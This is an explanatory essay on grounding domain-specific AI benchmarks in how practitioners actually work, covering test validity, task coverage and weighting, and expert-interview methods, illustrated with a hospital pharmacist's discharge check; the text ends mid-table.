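# Grounding Domain-Specific AI Evaluations in How Practitioners Actually Work

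## What it means for a test to match real work

A domain-specific evaluation tests an AI system on the work of one field, such as medicine, law, software engineering or biology. AI companies publish results from such tests when they release a new model. Hospitals and law firms look at them before they buy, and governments use them to assess whether a system could help someone cause serious harm. These readers want to know what would happen if a doctor, a lawyer or an attacker used the system in practice. The score comes from a smaller and tidier exercise, so how much they can learn from it depends on how closely that exercise resembles the work.

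One way to make a test more like real work is to base it on how practitioners do the job. A practitioner is someone who currently does the work, not someone who only studies, teaches or manages it. The methods for finding out how people do their jobs come mainly from human factors, the discipline that studies people at work, and are decades older than the AI systems being tested.

### From a task to a claim

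Most of these tests are benchmarks, sets of tasks that anyone can run on different systems under the same rules. The designer writes or collects the tasks and provides instructions, input material (such as a contract or a folder of code) and any tools the system may use, such as a search engine or a calculator. A scoring rule turns the system's answer into a mark. Some scoring rules compare the answer with a stored correct answer. Others run the submitted code, or have a person or a second AI model grade the answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The average of the marks is the aggregate score that appears in announcements and rankings.

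Each task in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, is a real problem report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The system receives the report and the code as it stood at the time, and submits a change, called a patch, which automatic checks pass or fail. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) explain in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that a high score supports the claim that the system can write patches that pass those checks, given that report and that code. The broader claim that it can do software engineering also covers clarifying what the customer wants, reviewing a colleague's code and undoing a release that has gone wrong, none of which the benchmark tests.

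Answering 90 per cent of a set of bar-examination questions correctly would not show that a system can do legal work. The questions cover legal rules and short printed facts, but a lawyer also has to notice when the client has left a fact out. Hua and colleagues consider labels such as "legal" or "healthcare" too broad for a score to support, because each field contains many activities with their own materials, responsibilities and products. Yet according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities.

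### Construct validity and ecological validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. AI benchmarks have the same difficulty because, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out, they measure abstract things indirectly, unlike rulers and scales.

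GSM8K, for example, is a benchmark of grade-school math word problems that its designers presented as a test of informal reasoning. But a model can also lose marks through arithmetic errors or gain them because the questions were in its training data. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what Matters* that scores drop significantly on a new set of similar questions. Some of the original score probably came from memorization. They still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, and have doubts only when people treat the results as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

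That verdict fits an account of validity in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), in which validity is a property of how a score is interpreted or used, not of the test itself. On this view, calling a benchmark valid requires saying what it is valid for. Consistent scores do not establish validity, since a benchmark can return the same result on every run while leaving out half of what it is supposed to cover.

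Ecological validity is how closely the conditions of a test resemble those in which people will apply its result. Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Ecologically Valid LLM Benchmarks*, ran a workshop with 23 journalists in the United States, who said that what counts as a good summary depends on its intended use. A summary that a reporter will use as raw material has to meet different criteria from one that goes straight to readers, and a summary of a narrative piece needs tension that a summary of a factual report does not. A benchmark that grades summaries without specifying who they are for still applies some set of criteria, which may not suit any newsroom.

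Bean and colleagues, a team of 29 experts, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4 per cent included evidence of construct validity, and only 31.2 per cent included a comparison to a more realistic setting. Exact matching against a stored answer was at least part of the scoring in 81.3 per cent. But the review stops at 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it misses several newer tests built around occupations.

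### Work as imagined and work as done

Tests that don't resemble the job were a problem before AI. In mid-20th-century France, psychologists used aptitude tests to select adults for training courses. Ombredane, a neuropsychologist, and Faverge, a statistician, found that these tests did not match the characteristics of real work tasks. Their 1955 book, *L'analyse du travail* ("The analysis of work"), became a foundation of ergonomics in the French-speaking world. That tradition distinguishes prescribed work, which is the instructions for a job and the constraints management puts on it, from real work, which is what people do when they carry out the job. The French ergonomist Daniellou describes this opposition as long-standing.

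Safety researchers later took up the distinction as one between work as imagined and work as done. *Can we ever imagine how work is done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) defines work as imagined as people's explicit or implicit assumptions about how work should be done. Work as done is how someone actually does it, in a particular case or routinely. Hollnagel begins explaining the gap by noting that to prescribe work, one must first imagine the conditions in which it will be done, such as having the right information to hand and the right colleague on shift. Outside a few highly regular industries, those conditions don't hold, so people adjust.

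People who plan their own work adjust easily, because they notice within hours when the plan doesn't match the work and change one or the other. People who write procedures for others, in another place and at another time, rely on incomplete and partly outdated information and have little chance to notice a mismatch. A benchmark designer working from textbooks and job descriptions has the same problem, with an added disadvantage. A nurse who receives an unworkable procedure can depart from it and complain, but an AI system under test has only the task as written, so anything the designer failed to imagine is missing from the test.

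Hollnagel and Clay-Williams stress that written procedures and actual practice can be compared without judging either one right. A step that experienced staff skip may be useless, or it may be a safeguard that is needed only once a year. A test designer who notices such a difference should ask about it before writing a scoring rule that rewards or penalizes the shortcut.

### A pharmacist at discharge

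One example of real work is a hospital pharmacist checking a patient's medicines before the patient goes home. This check is part of medication reconciliation, in which staff make sure that accurate and complete information about a patient's medicines is passed from one place of care to the next.

An outsider testing an AI system on this job would probably write a drug-interaction quiz. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a careful one in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, with 750 items that three board-certified pharmacists reviewed. Some items give two drugs and a possible severity category for their interaction. Others give one drug and two candidates, exactly one of which interacts with it, or a list of four to six drugs that contains exactly one interacting pair. This knowledge matters to patients, but the researchers observe that ordinary rule-based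 software already identifies every interaction in its database when queried.

An invented but ordinary patient, a woman of 74, is due to leave hospital this afternoon after a week's stay. Her family doctor's record lists ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, at 10 milligrams a day, but she remembers taking 5. According to the hospital chart, a doctor stopped the ramipril on her second day, giving only "acutely unwell" as the reason. She also has a prescription for spironolactone, which can raise potassium in the blood to dangerous levels when combined with ramipril. In the quiz, this is one easy question about whether the two drugs interact. On the ward, the pharmacist must find out whether she was taking both, at what dose, why the ramipril was stopped and whether it should start again. The doctor who can decide whether to restart it is on a ward round, and the patient's lift home is waiting.

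Hospital studies bear out each of these difficulties:

- **Conflicting lists.** Andersen, Gemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Medicines Reconciliation in the Emergency Department*, compared Denmark's shared electronic medication record with what 100 newly arrived patients really took. For 81 of them the two differed at least once, most often because the record still held a drug the patient no longer used.
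- **Memory and other sources.** On the geriatric ward in *The Introduction of a Full Medication Review Process in a Local Hospital*, interviews with patients or carers exposed discrepancies equal to 11 per cent of the entries on the final lists. Calls to community pharmacies exposed another 12 per cent.
- **Missing reasons.** Pharmacists at two Australian hospitals told Percival, Gillespie and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of a pharmacist‑led discharge intervention to improve medication information handover*, that doctors often left the reason for a change unclear, or gave it only by telephone. One pharmacist had finished the preparation and then waited three hours for prescriptions because the doctors were still on their rounds.

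Real discharges also involve more medicines than the quiz does. Soudah, Percival and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating time-based outcomes of a pharmacist–doctor collaborative discharge medication reconciliation model*, timed discharges at one of the same hospitals, where the 65 patients under usual care went home with a median of 13 medicines. Doctors had fully completed their part of the reconciliation for 44 of them, and the median wait for it after the decision to discharge was 76 minutes. Reaching the doctor before the patient leaves matters because it is harder afterwards. In the German surveys reported in *Continuity of medication information transfer and continuous medication supply during hospital-to-home transitions*, 73.4 per cent of community pharmacies said they could not reach hospital staff in time when they had a query.

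### Three ways a test can miss the work

The quiz doesn't match this patient's case in its choice of tasks, its conditions or its standard of success. A designer can fix one of these faults without fixing the others.

A test has the wrong tasks when it samples activities that are a small or unrepresentative part of the job. Spotting an interaction is a small part of the pharmacist's afternoon. The pharmacist spends most of the effort establishing an accurate list and deciding which discrepancy is worth a telephone call. Examinations commonly sample the wrong tasks. Li and colleagues point out that standard test questions capture facts a person can state, but do not easily capture practical know-how or tacit knowledge, which a skilled person uses but cannot readily put into words.

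Unrealistic test conditions are harder to spot, because the material itself can be entirely real. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, used the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients. An intensive-care doctor and a clinical pharmacist verified every list for accuracy and completeness before the AI system saw it. The system then received one fixed prompt per patient and gave one reply. The researchers reasonably present this as a controlled benchmark and don't claim it reflects live consultation. A hospital manager who read the result as evidence about medication reconciliation would be overlooking that two professionals had already verified the lists.

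The definition of success can change a test's result even when the tasks and patients stay the same. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) covers 206 patients in whom a clinician had confirmed a significant prescribing problem. If raising any problem counts as success, the AI system succeeded with all 206. It identified every problem correctly in 121 patients (58.7 per cent), and in 71 (about a third of the 206) it also proposed a fully correct remedy. A doctor who had to act on the output would care more about how often the remedy was also correct, though a developer could truthfully advertise a 100 per cent success rate.

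The right standard depends on who receives the work. Hua and colleagues use "work product" to mean what a system leaves for the next person to check, file, run or act on, including sources and notes as well as the visible text. For the patient on ramipril, the work product is a list that her family doctor and community pharmacist can follow, with the reason for each change. A list with the correct drugs but no reason for stopping ramipril would match an answer key, but the family doctor would have to guess why it was stopped. Hua and colleagues want every benchmark report to state the work activity, the tested setting and the work product. With all three, a reader can check for each of the faults above.

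### Useful and dangerous capabilities

Evaluators test AI systems on professional work for two different reasons. A usefulness evaluation is meant to show whether a system helps with legitimate work, or does it well enough for people to use. A dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to show whether a system could do serious harm or help someone else do it, for instance by breaking into a computer network or producing a pathogen. Both raise the same question of construct validity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which grades studies of whether AI systems might escape human control, puts construct validity first in its scoring scheme. To earn the top grade, a study must, among other things, rule out explanations such as memorisation.

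Scores that are too high and scores that are too low cause different harms. If a usefulness score is too high, a hospital may hand discharge checks to a system that overlooks the stopped ramipril, and staff who trust the system may check less carefully themselves. If it is too low, the hospital turns down a tool that would have freed its pharmacists for patients who need them, and the loss goes unnoticed because nobody records the harm of not buying a tool. If a dangerous-capability score is too low, a company may release a system that gives real help to an attacker, and may be unable to reverse the damage. If it is too high, companies may withhold the system from biologists and security staff who would use it for protection, and officials who have heard several false alarms may discount a true one.

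Simplifying the work can raise or lower a score. Tidy inputs make a task easier than the job, while a ban on search tools or a limit of one attempt can make it harder than anything a determined user would face. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accordingly warns against relying on benchmark results alone as assurance of safety or capability in policy decisions. Developers also have a commercial reason to welcome high scores for usefulness and low scores for danger, and people seldom look hard for faults in results they hoped to get.

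## Choosing which parts of a job to test

No test can include every patient a pharmacist sees or every contract a lawyer reads, so the designer has to divide the job into units, choose which ones to test and decide how much each counts towards the score. A mistake in any of these choices affects the result, even if the individual tasks are realistic.

### The size of the unit

An occupation is too large a unit to test, for the same reason that "healthcare" is too broad a label for a score, but a component skill such as summarising or retrieving documents is too small. Hua and colleagues give the example of investigation, where retrieving the right records is only one step. An investigator also has to choose between records, compare and interpret them, and present a finding that someone else can check. A retrieval score is evidence about investigation only if the test also covers those steps.

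Their middle level is the work activity, a kind of work found in many occupations. The pharmacist preparing the 74-year-old woman for discharge is investigating when she works out what the patient was taking, coordinating when she calls the doctor, and record-keeping when she corrects the list. The drug-interaction quiz covers part of one activity, inspection, which means checking something against rules or standards.

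Hua and colleagues used O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, to find out how many such activities there are. O\*NET describes each occupation in short statements. One of the 22 for lawyers is to analyse the probable outcomes of cases using legal precedents. The researchers took the statements for technical, analytical and managerial occupations and, with a language model's help, removed those about mainly manual, performing or routine clerical work, which left 12,464. A stricter screen cut these to 8,372. They rewrote the remaining statements without any profession's vocabulary, and software grouped them by meaning into 108 clusters. An expert panel rejected three attempts to merge the clusters, into 38, 39 and 16 activities, before accepting a fourth with 18. The researchers then sorted all 12,464 statements under the 18 labels.

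They also tried the labels on 5,826 skills selected from ESCO, the European Commission's catalogue of skills and occupations. A language model matched 98.3 per cent of these skills to a label.

| Work activity | O\*NET statements | Share of O\*NET statements | Share of ESCO skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 1,732 | 13.9% | 11.9% |
| Administration | 1,517 | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| Design | 992 | 8.0% | 11.6% |
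| Inspection | 963 | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| Troubleshooting | 902 | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| Record-keeping | 882 | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Teaching | 814 | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| Carrying out procedures | 735 | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Representation (acting for a client or organisation) | 615 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Coordination | 603 | 4.8% | 8.7% |
| Creative production | 543 | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| Fabrication | 505 | 4.1% | 9.5% |
| Appraisal | 453 | 3.6% | 2.0% |
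| Advising | 403 | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Investigation | 377 | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Emergency response | 212 | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-study | 186 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Rule enforcement | 30 | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The same labels apply to both catalogues, but in different proportions, because O\*NET lists tasks and ESCO lists abilities. A designer who sampled test tasks in proportion to the entries would give advising nearly three times as much weight under ESCO as under O\*NET, even though the work is the same. Hua and colleagues therefore warn that the counts are not labour-market weights.

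A single test task can also involve several activities. In one task from APEX-SWE, a software-engineering benchmark, the system writes a script that uploads a file of users to cloud storage. Hua and colleagues classify this task as mainly carrying out a procedure and keeping records, with some troubleshooting if the script fails at first. Because a pass or fail mark doesn't show which activity caused a failure, they want designers to list the activities each task requires, leaving out any that appear only in its background story.

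### What existing tests cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) measures which kinds of work existing tests sample. The researchers collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps in a setting such as a web browser. Many of the 72,342 tasks in these benchmarks were similar, so the researchers sampled each benchmark until further tasks added almost no new kinds of work. A language model then matched the resulting 10,288 tasks to O\*NET's occupations and skills. In a hand check of 90 examples, two human annotators and the model agreed about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then compared the matches with employment and pay across 1,016 US occupations.

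Computing and mathematics (here mostly programming) dominate the benchmarks but account for only 7.6 per cent of US employment. Of the 19,179 examples compared, 1.4 per cent were in management, 0.7 per cent in architecture and engineering and 0.3 per cent in legal work. These shares are small even though a language model classified at least 70 per cent of the work in each of these fields as digital. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, because designers favour tasks that are easy to state in writing and easy to check.

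Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't broaden a benchmark's coverage. WebShop's 12,251 online-shopping tasks touch 8.7 per cent of the work domains in the study, while the 220 tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional documents and other deliverables, touch 47.8 per cent. The skills tested are also unbalanced, with the benchmarks concentrating on getting information and working with computers and including very little interaction with other people.

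A programming benchmark can still be a good test of programming. The imbalance matters when someone averages the popular benchmarks and presents the result as progress on work in general. A designer testing one job has no reason to match the national workforce, but should compare the mix of tasks in the test with the mix of work in that job.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (October 2026) applies a similar method to 29 benchmarks. Mercor recruits professionals to produce training and test material for AI developers, so it could sell material to fill any gap it finds, and some of the 29 benchmarks are its own. The paper counts an O\*NET task as covered if a language model matched at least five test prompts to it. By that rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task.

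Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90 per cent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. This figure is less certain, because a language model estimated the time spent on each task. Mercor left out benchmarks that leading models have already mastered and limited how many it took from each group of occupations. It acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is, by an amount that is hard to bound.

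The two maps seem to disagree about law because they measure coverage differently. Mercor counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more prompts, and five of seven legal occupations qualify. Wang and colleagues measured law's share of all examples. Mercor also found that the benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks. Five prompts are also very few for estimating how well a system does a task, because one more failure lowers the score by 20 percentage points.

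### Where the list of tasks comes from

Both maps and the 18 activities depend on O\*NET. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review of 19 major studies, reports that most other research on AI and jobs does too. A task that O\*NET omits is likely to be missing from all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Researchers use O\*NET because it spans the whole economy and already divides occupations into tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) derived more than 3,000 text-based tasks from it and collected over 17,000 evaluations from workers in the relevant jobs. Few teams could cover so many occupations if they had to study each one from scratch.

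That breadth makes O\*NET statements vague, and they leave out the procedures, tools and documents of any particular workplace. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) identifies "Computer and Information Research Scientists" as the database's nearest match for the work of AI researchers. The first task listed for that occupation is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

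Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, proposes a list of more than sixty finer tasks in six categories. One group of tasks covers watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. A test designer could adapt this rule by dividing any activity in which a system might be good at one part and bad at another. But Epoch AI compiled the list from published work and brainstorming, and is still asking AI researchers to correct it, so some of it may describe work as imagined.

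O\*NET also misses some tasks altogether. For *TaskNet*, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) built task lists from interviews with workers instead. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, reports that 132 workers in six occupations described 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET. The interviews had gaps too. They matched only 75 per cent of the tasks that O\*NET lists for those occupations and 72.5 per cent of the activities in employers' job postings, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). Some of the unmatched tasks may be obsolete. Others may be real work that nobody mentioned, since there were only about 22 interviewees per occupation.

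Usage logs, AI companies' records of what people ask their systems to do, show real behaviour rather than descriptions of it, but they only include work that people already bring to an AI system. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) applied labels from the logs of the AI company Anthropic to O\*NET, and the labels fitted only 2,347 of 17,925 occupation-task records, or about 13 per cent. The logs don't show whether people don't use AI for the remaining tasks because it does them badly or because they have never tried it.

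Logs are also hard to assign to occupations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a national survey of US workers and concluded that log-based measures put too many chats into generic activities that many occupations share. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, found that 16.8 per cent of work-related ChatGPT messages concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. Engineering tasks were among those that spread most widely to other occupations, so a large number of coding requests may reveal little about what engineers do.

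Another approach is to ask workers what they want. In the WORKBank survey, more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like AI to take over each duty O\*NET lists for their occupation. For *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) used these ratings to build 130 test tasks in 35 occupations. They kept occupations with an average rating above 3 and ranked them by total wages, then dropped duties they could not grade or turn into a digital task.

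Reporters, for instance, most wanted to hand over to AI the work of checking facts against reference materials, so the JobBench task for reporters requires comparing water-quality data, government guidance and surveillance records from several years. GDPval's equivalent task is to edit a story from a pre-assembled packet of sources. Models that scored above 70 on GDPval scored below 40 on JobBench's main set, but the choice of duties doesn't explain the whole gap, because JobBench's files are also messier and sometimes conflict.

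A worker may want to hand over a duty that takes little time and does little harm when it is done badly. JobBench also leaves out the duties that workers want to keep, so a perfect score would show only that a system can do the parts of a reporter's job that reporters want to hand over. That is useful to a newsroom deciding what to buy.

Practitioners can also check a list someone else drafted. MedHELM, a suite of medical benchmarks, has a taxonomy of 121 tasks that 29 clinicians helped check. Clinicians can spot a category that makes no sense on a ward, and the tasks are closer to medical work than the 18 general activities. But approving listed tasks is easier than noticing missing ones, and approval doesn't establish how often each task comes up.

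These sources have different gaps, so a designer can use one to correct another. For hospital pharmacists, the designer might begin with the O\*NET statements, ask several working pharmacists to delete, split and add tasks, and then look at logs for new uses of AI that the pharmacists did not mention. The designer has to use records or observation to find out how often each task occurs and how long it takes.

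### How much each part should count

Suppose an in-house lawyer reviews contracts from suppliers. The lawyer compares each contract with the company's standard terms, asks colleagues what the deal is meant to achieve, and negotiates changes with the supplier. The figures below are invented.

| Part of the job | Share of time | AI system's success rate | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
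| Comparing terms | 50% | 90% | 45 points |
| Finding out what the deal is for | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| Negotiating | 20% | 60% | 12 points |
| Whole job | 100% | | 69 points |

Each contribution is the share of time multiplied by the success rate, and the contributions add up to 69 per cent. A benchmark that tested only the comparison of terms would give a score of 90 per cent. Designers are likely to make this mistake because the contract and the standard terms are both documents and the differences between them are easy to mark.

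A contract comes out right only if the system gets all three parts right. If failures in one part are unrelated to failures in the others, about 22 per cent of contracts come out right (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6), not 69 per cent.

Weighting by time suits a manager who wants to know how many hours a system might save. It is less suitable for one who is worried about mistakes, because a two-minute decision can do more damage than a day of drafting. That manager could instead weight each part by how often it occurs multiplied by what a failure costs. Every contract here goes through each part once, so only the cost matters. If a failure costs £1,000 in comparing terms, £10,000 in finding out what the deal is for and £4,000 in negotiating, the weights are 1/15, 10/15 and 4/15, and the score falls from 69 to 49 per cent. If the first two costs were swapped, the same system would score 79 per cent.

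Because the weights matter so much, a designer should publish the success rate for each part so that buyers can apply their own weights. Reporting the expected loss may be even clearer. With the first set of costs, the expected loss is £7,700 per contract, of which £6,000 comes from misunderstanding the purpose of the deal. A manager could respond by keeping a lawyer on that part of the job.

It is harder to find data on the harm mistakes cause than on the time tasks take. Practitioners can rank the mistakes they fear most, and incident records offer a partial check on those rankings. JAAT's *Extensions of occupational relatedness*, part of a project that draws workforce data from job advertisements, matches 111,109 US workplace accident reports to O\*NET tasks. An AI model then reviewed the matches, leaving 610 tasks that were tied to the incident in at least one report. A common task can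 appear in many reports without being especially dangerous, so a designer would need to divide the counts by how often people do the task. Accident reports also contain little about office work. To assess the harm from a wrong medicine list or a missed court deadline, a designer would need hospital incident reports or negligence claims.

Rare but serious duties need more test tasks than their share of working time would give them. If a designer draws 100 tasks in proportion to time, a duty that takes 2 per cent of the day gets two, and the AI's measured success rate on it can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. The designer can instead write 30 tasks for that duty, report the result separately and weight the duty at 2 per cent in any time-based average.

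For dangerous capabilities, an average score across the parts of a job can mislead even with carefully chosen weights. An attack may depend on one step that most people cannot manage. A system that performs that step reliably could make the attack possible even if it is poor overall, while a system that does everything else well adds little for an attacker who is stuck there. The evaluator therefore has to find out which steps stop attackers in practice and test those most thoroughly.

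## Recruiting practitioners and finding out what they do

A designer who has decided which parts of a job to test still has to learn how people do them. Practitioners are the main source, but what the designer learns from them depends on who takes part and how they are questioned. Simply asking an expert to describe the job misses much of what a test needs.

### Whom to ask

The practitioners who are easiest to recruit may not know the work best. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988), a guide for the US Army on interviewing experts, warns that senior people are often too busy for long interviews, so an organisation may offer junior staff instead. Skilled people who dislike talking about their work tend to decline. Managers often nominate experts by rank or years of service, but neither reliably indicates performance.

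Former practitioners have more time and can speak freely about an old employer, but they describe the job as it was when they left. A retired pharmacist may never have used the hospital's current record system. People who manage or teach the work usually talk about it fluently, but they often know the official procedure (work as imagined) best. Both groups can help with background and rare events, but a current practitioner should check what they say about tools, rules and daily routine.

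Seniority affects what current practitioners can report. A senior pharmacist handles the hardest cases but may no longer notice the routine steps. A colleague two years into the job has seen fewer hard cases but remembers more clearly where beginners go wrong. Recent learners are especially useful for a dangerous-capability test, because the evaluator needs to know which steps stop people, and a security tester with twenty years' experience may have forgotten which step once took a month.

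The designer should also recruit people who receive the work. The family doctor and the community pharmacist who get the discharge list know which omissions force them to call the hospital. But they see only the finished list, and may ask for more explanation than the ward staff have time to write.

Volunteers for an AI project may also differ from their colleagues in their attitude to AI. All 23 journalists in Li and colleagues' workshop had already worked with AI in news or helped develop it, and a few now taught journalism instead of practising it. They were well placed to discuss how to evaluate AI, but less likely to notice the problems a reporter new to it would have.

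Who runs the project can also affect which practitioners agree to take part. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The experts, who were the university's own teaching consultants, said they took part because they trusted the institution and would have been less comfortable helping a company. A commercial developer recruiting from the same profession would probably get a different group. One consultant, a self-described AI sceptic, was glad to be included, and designers may have to seek out such people.

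### Informant, author, reviewer or co-designer

Practitioners can take part in four ways. An informant answers questions about the work or lets someone watch it, and the evaluation's designer writes the tasks. An author writes tasks or model answers. A reviewer checks material that someone else drafted, and a co-designer helps decide what to test and what counts as success.

Reviewing a draft takes the least of a practitioner's time, so it is popular with designers. But the draft influences the reviewer's judgment. Klein and MacGregor cite research in which people who were given a framework for thinking about a problem judged the framework to be more complete than it was.

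Practitioners who write tasks can include things the designer has never heard of, but they usually write from memory, so they leave out whatever they forget. Co-designers have the most influence, but they need time to learn how AI tests work and may need help keeping the test separate from the product it is testing. Informants need no such training, but they can't control how the designer interprets their answers. A sensible approach is to interview practitioners as informants first, then ask some of them to review the finished tasks, along with others who weren't interviewed.

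### What experts leave out

With practice, people stop paying attention to many of the steps in a task, and then leave them out when describing it. Researchers have measured these omissions among surgeons, whose procedures have steps that can be listed and counted.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past damage in the main artery of the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, and five did so with visual aids and surgical instruments in front of them. The researchers interviewed the remaining surgeon, chosen at random, using cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for bringing out the cues, judgements and strategies that experts use. The other nine left out nearly 70 per cent of the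 necessary decision steps, and the interview produced a description about 70 per cent more complete and accurate than theirs. Having the instruments to hand also helped, so an evaluation designer could ask a pharmacist to talk through their work with a real, anonymised chart in front of them.

One interviewee is too few to show how much such interviews vary. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compared three experts under two conditions. The researchers filmed them teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open the airway, and later interviewed them about it. The researchers also carried out cognitive task analysis of the procedure with three more surgeons and drew up a master list of 46 steps.

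| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average number left out when teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

Even when the experts mentioned an action, they often did not explain how to perform it. They explained how for only 13 per cent of the 27 actions. In the interviews, they recalled an average of 20 of the 46 steps before prompting and 31 after it.

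The master list came from the same kind of interview that the study was assessing, which probably favours the method. A step that no surgeon mentioned would not be on the list. The finding that experts leave things out doesn't depend on that comparison, because the surgeons didn't mention steps that they or their colleagues supplied when prompted.

Even with prompting, the experts left out about a third of the steps, so one good interview isn't enough. If each expert missed a third of the steps at random, two experts together would miss about 11 per cent and three about 4 per cent. The real figures are likely to be higher, because steps that have become automatic for one surgeon have probably become automatic for others. A designer therefore needs several practitioners and more than one method.

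### Watching people at work

Observation can reveal details that practitioners might forget or not think worth mentioning in an interview. An observer on the ward would see how often nurses interrupt the pharmacist and which screens she keeps open side by side. Researchers can combine observation with contextual inquiry, a form of interview in which they visit people where they work and ask about what they are doing, either at the time or soon afterwards.

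A researcher from Szymanski and colleagues' group joined the chatbot team as a member and observed it for 70.8 hours over 12 weeks. The researcher took brief notes during meetings and expanded them the same day into field notes under fixed headings, which included decision points, reasons and trade-offs. The researcher also held informal interviews after meetings and key episodes, such as a change to the grading criteria. The team had three developers, so the study took more than 23 hours of observation per developer, not counting analysis.

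The notes depend heavily on who takes them. In this study, one researcher led the analysis and discussed it with the co-authors, but nobody formally checked whether a second person would classify the notes the same way. Where possible, a designer should send two observers to some of the same sessions and compare their notes. Being part of the team gave the researcher access to private messages and the reasoning behind decisions, but an embedded observer can also influence the work being studied.

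Observation can also change the behavior it is meant to record. The chatbot's developers had hoped to record real consultations between the university's consultants and lecturers, but dropped the idea because recording might have discouraged lecturers from coming and changed what they said. Observers may also miss rare events. An observer could spend a month on a ward without seeing a discharge go badly wrong.

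### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud session, a practitioner does a task while saying whatever comes to mind. The researcher transcribes the recording and marks what information the practitioner used and in what order. The session takes little longer than the task, but transcribing and marking add many hours.

Klein and MacGregor point out that unfamiliar problems produce fuller transcripts than familiar ones, because people solve familiar problems too quickly and automatically to comment on them. A practitioner may therefore say least about the familiar tasks that make up most of the job. People are also unused to putting their thinking into words, and can distort it when they try. If the researcher keeps asking "why", the practitioner may give reasons that played no part in the decision.

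Practitioners often can't think aloud during real work. A pharmacist, for example, cannot comment on a patient's unreliable memory while sitting at her bedside. *Getting inside the expert head* (2018) used video to get round this problem. Four experienced trauma team leaders wore eye-tracking glasses while they led ten real resuscitations. Afterwards, each leader watched the recording, filmed from their own viewpoint, and answered questions about it. The recording shows where the leaders looked, so they don't have to reconstruct that from memory, though looking at a monitor doesn't prove that they used the reading. Collecting the ten cases took 18 months.

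### The critical decision method

The critical decision method is an interview about one difficult case that the practitioner has handled. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes it as a variant of J. C. Flanagan's critical incident technique (1954), with added questions about cues and about how the expert told one kind of situation from another. According to Klein and MacGregor, experts handle routine cases too automatically to explain them, while a completely new problem makes everyone a beginner. The most informative cases lie between the two, where the outcome depended on the practitioner's experience.

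The interviewer goes through the case several times. Suppose the interviewee is the pharmacist who handled the discharge of the 74-year-old woman on ramipril. The patient and the pharmacist's answers are both invented.

The interviewer first asks for a recent case, ideally from the past three months, that someone with less experience might have got wrong. The pharmacist picks the ramipril case and tells the whole story in three minutes, almost without interruption. The dose differed between records, she made some calls, the doctor agreed to leave the ramipril off, and the patient went home with a letter.

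On the second pass, the interviewer and the pharmacist draw a timeline together, and the interviewer asks what she knew at each point. The pharmacist now remembers that she looked at the blood results before opening the list of medicines. She had also called the community pharmacy before trying to reach the doctor, because she wanted to have a proposal ready when he answered.

The third pass focuses on the moments when her view of the case changed or she could have acted differently. The interviewer asks what she saw or heard, what it meant to her and what else she might have done. Most of the cues emerge here, and the interviewer then asks what a newly qualified pharmacist would have made of each one.

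| Cue | What the pharmacist concluded | What a newcomer might do |
|---|---|---|
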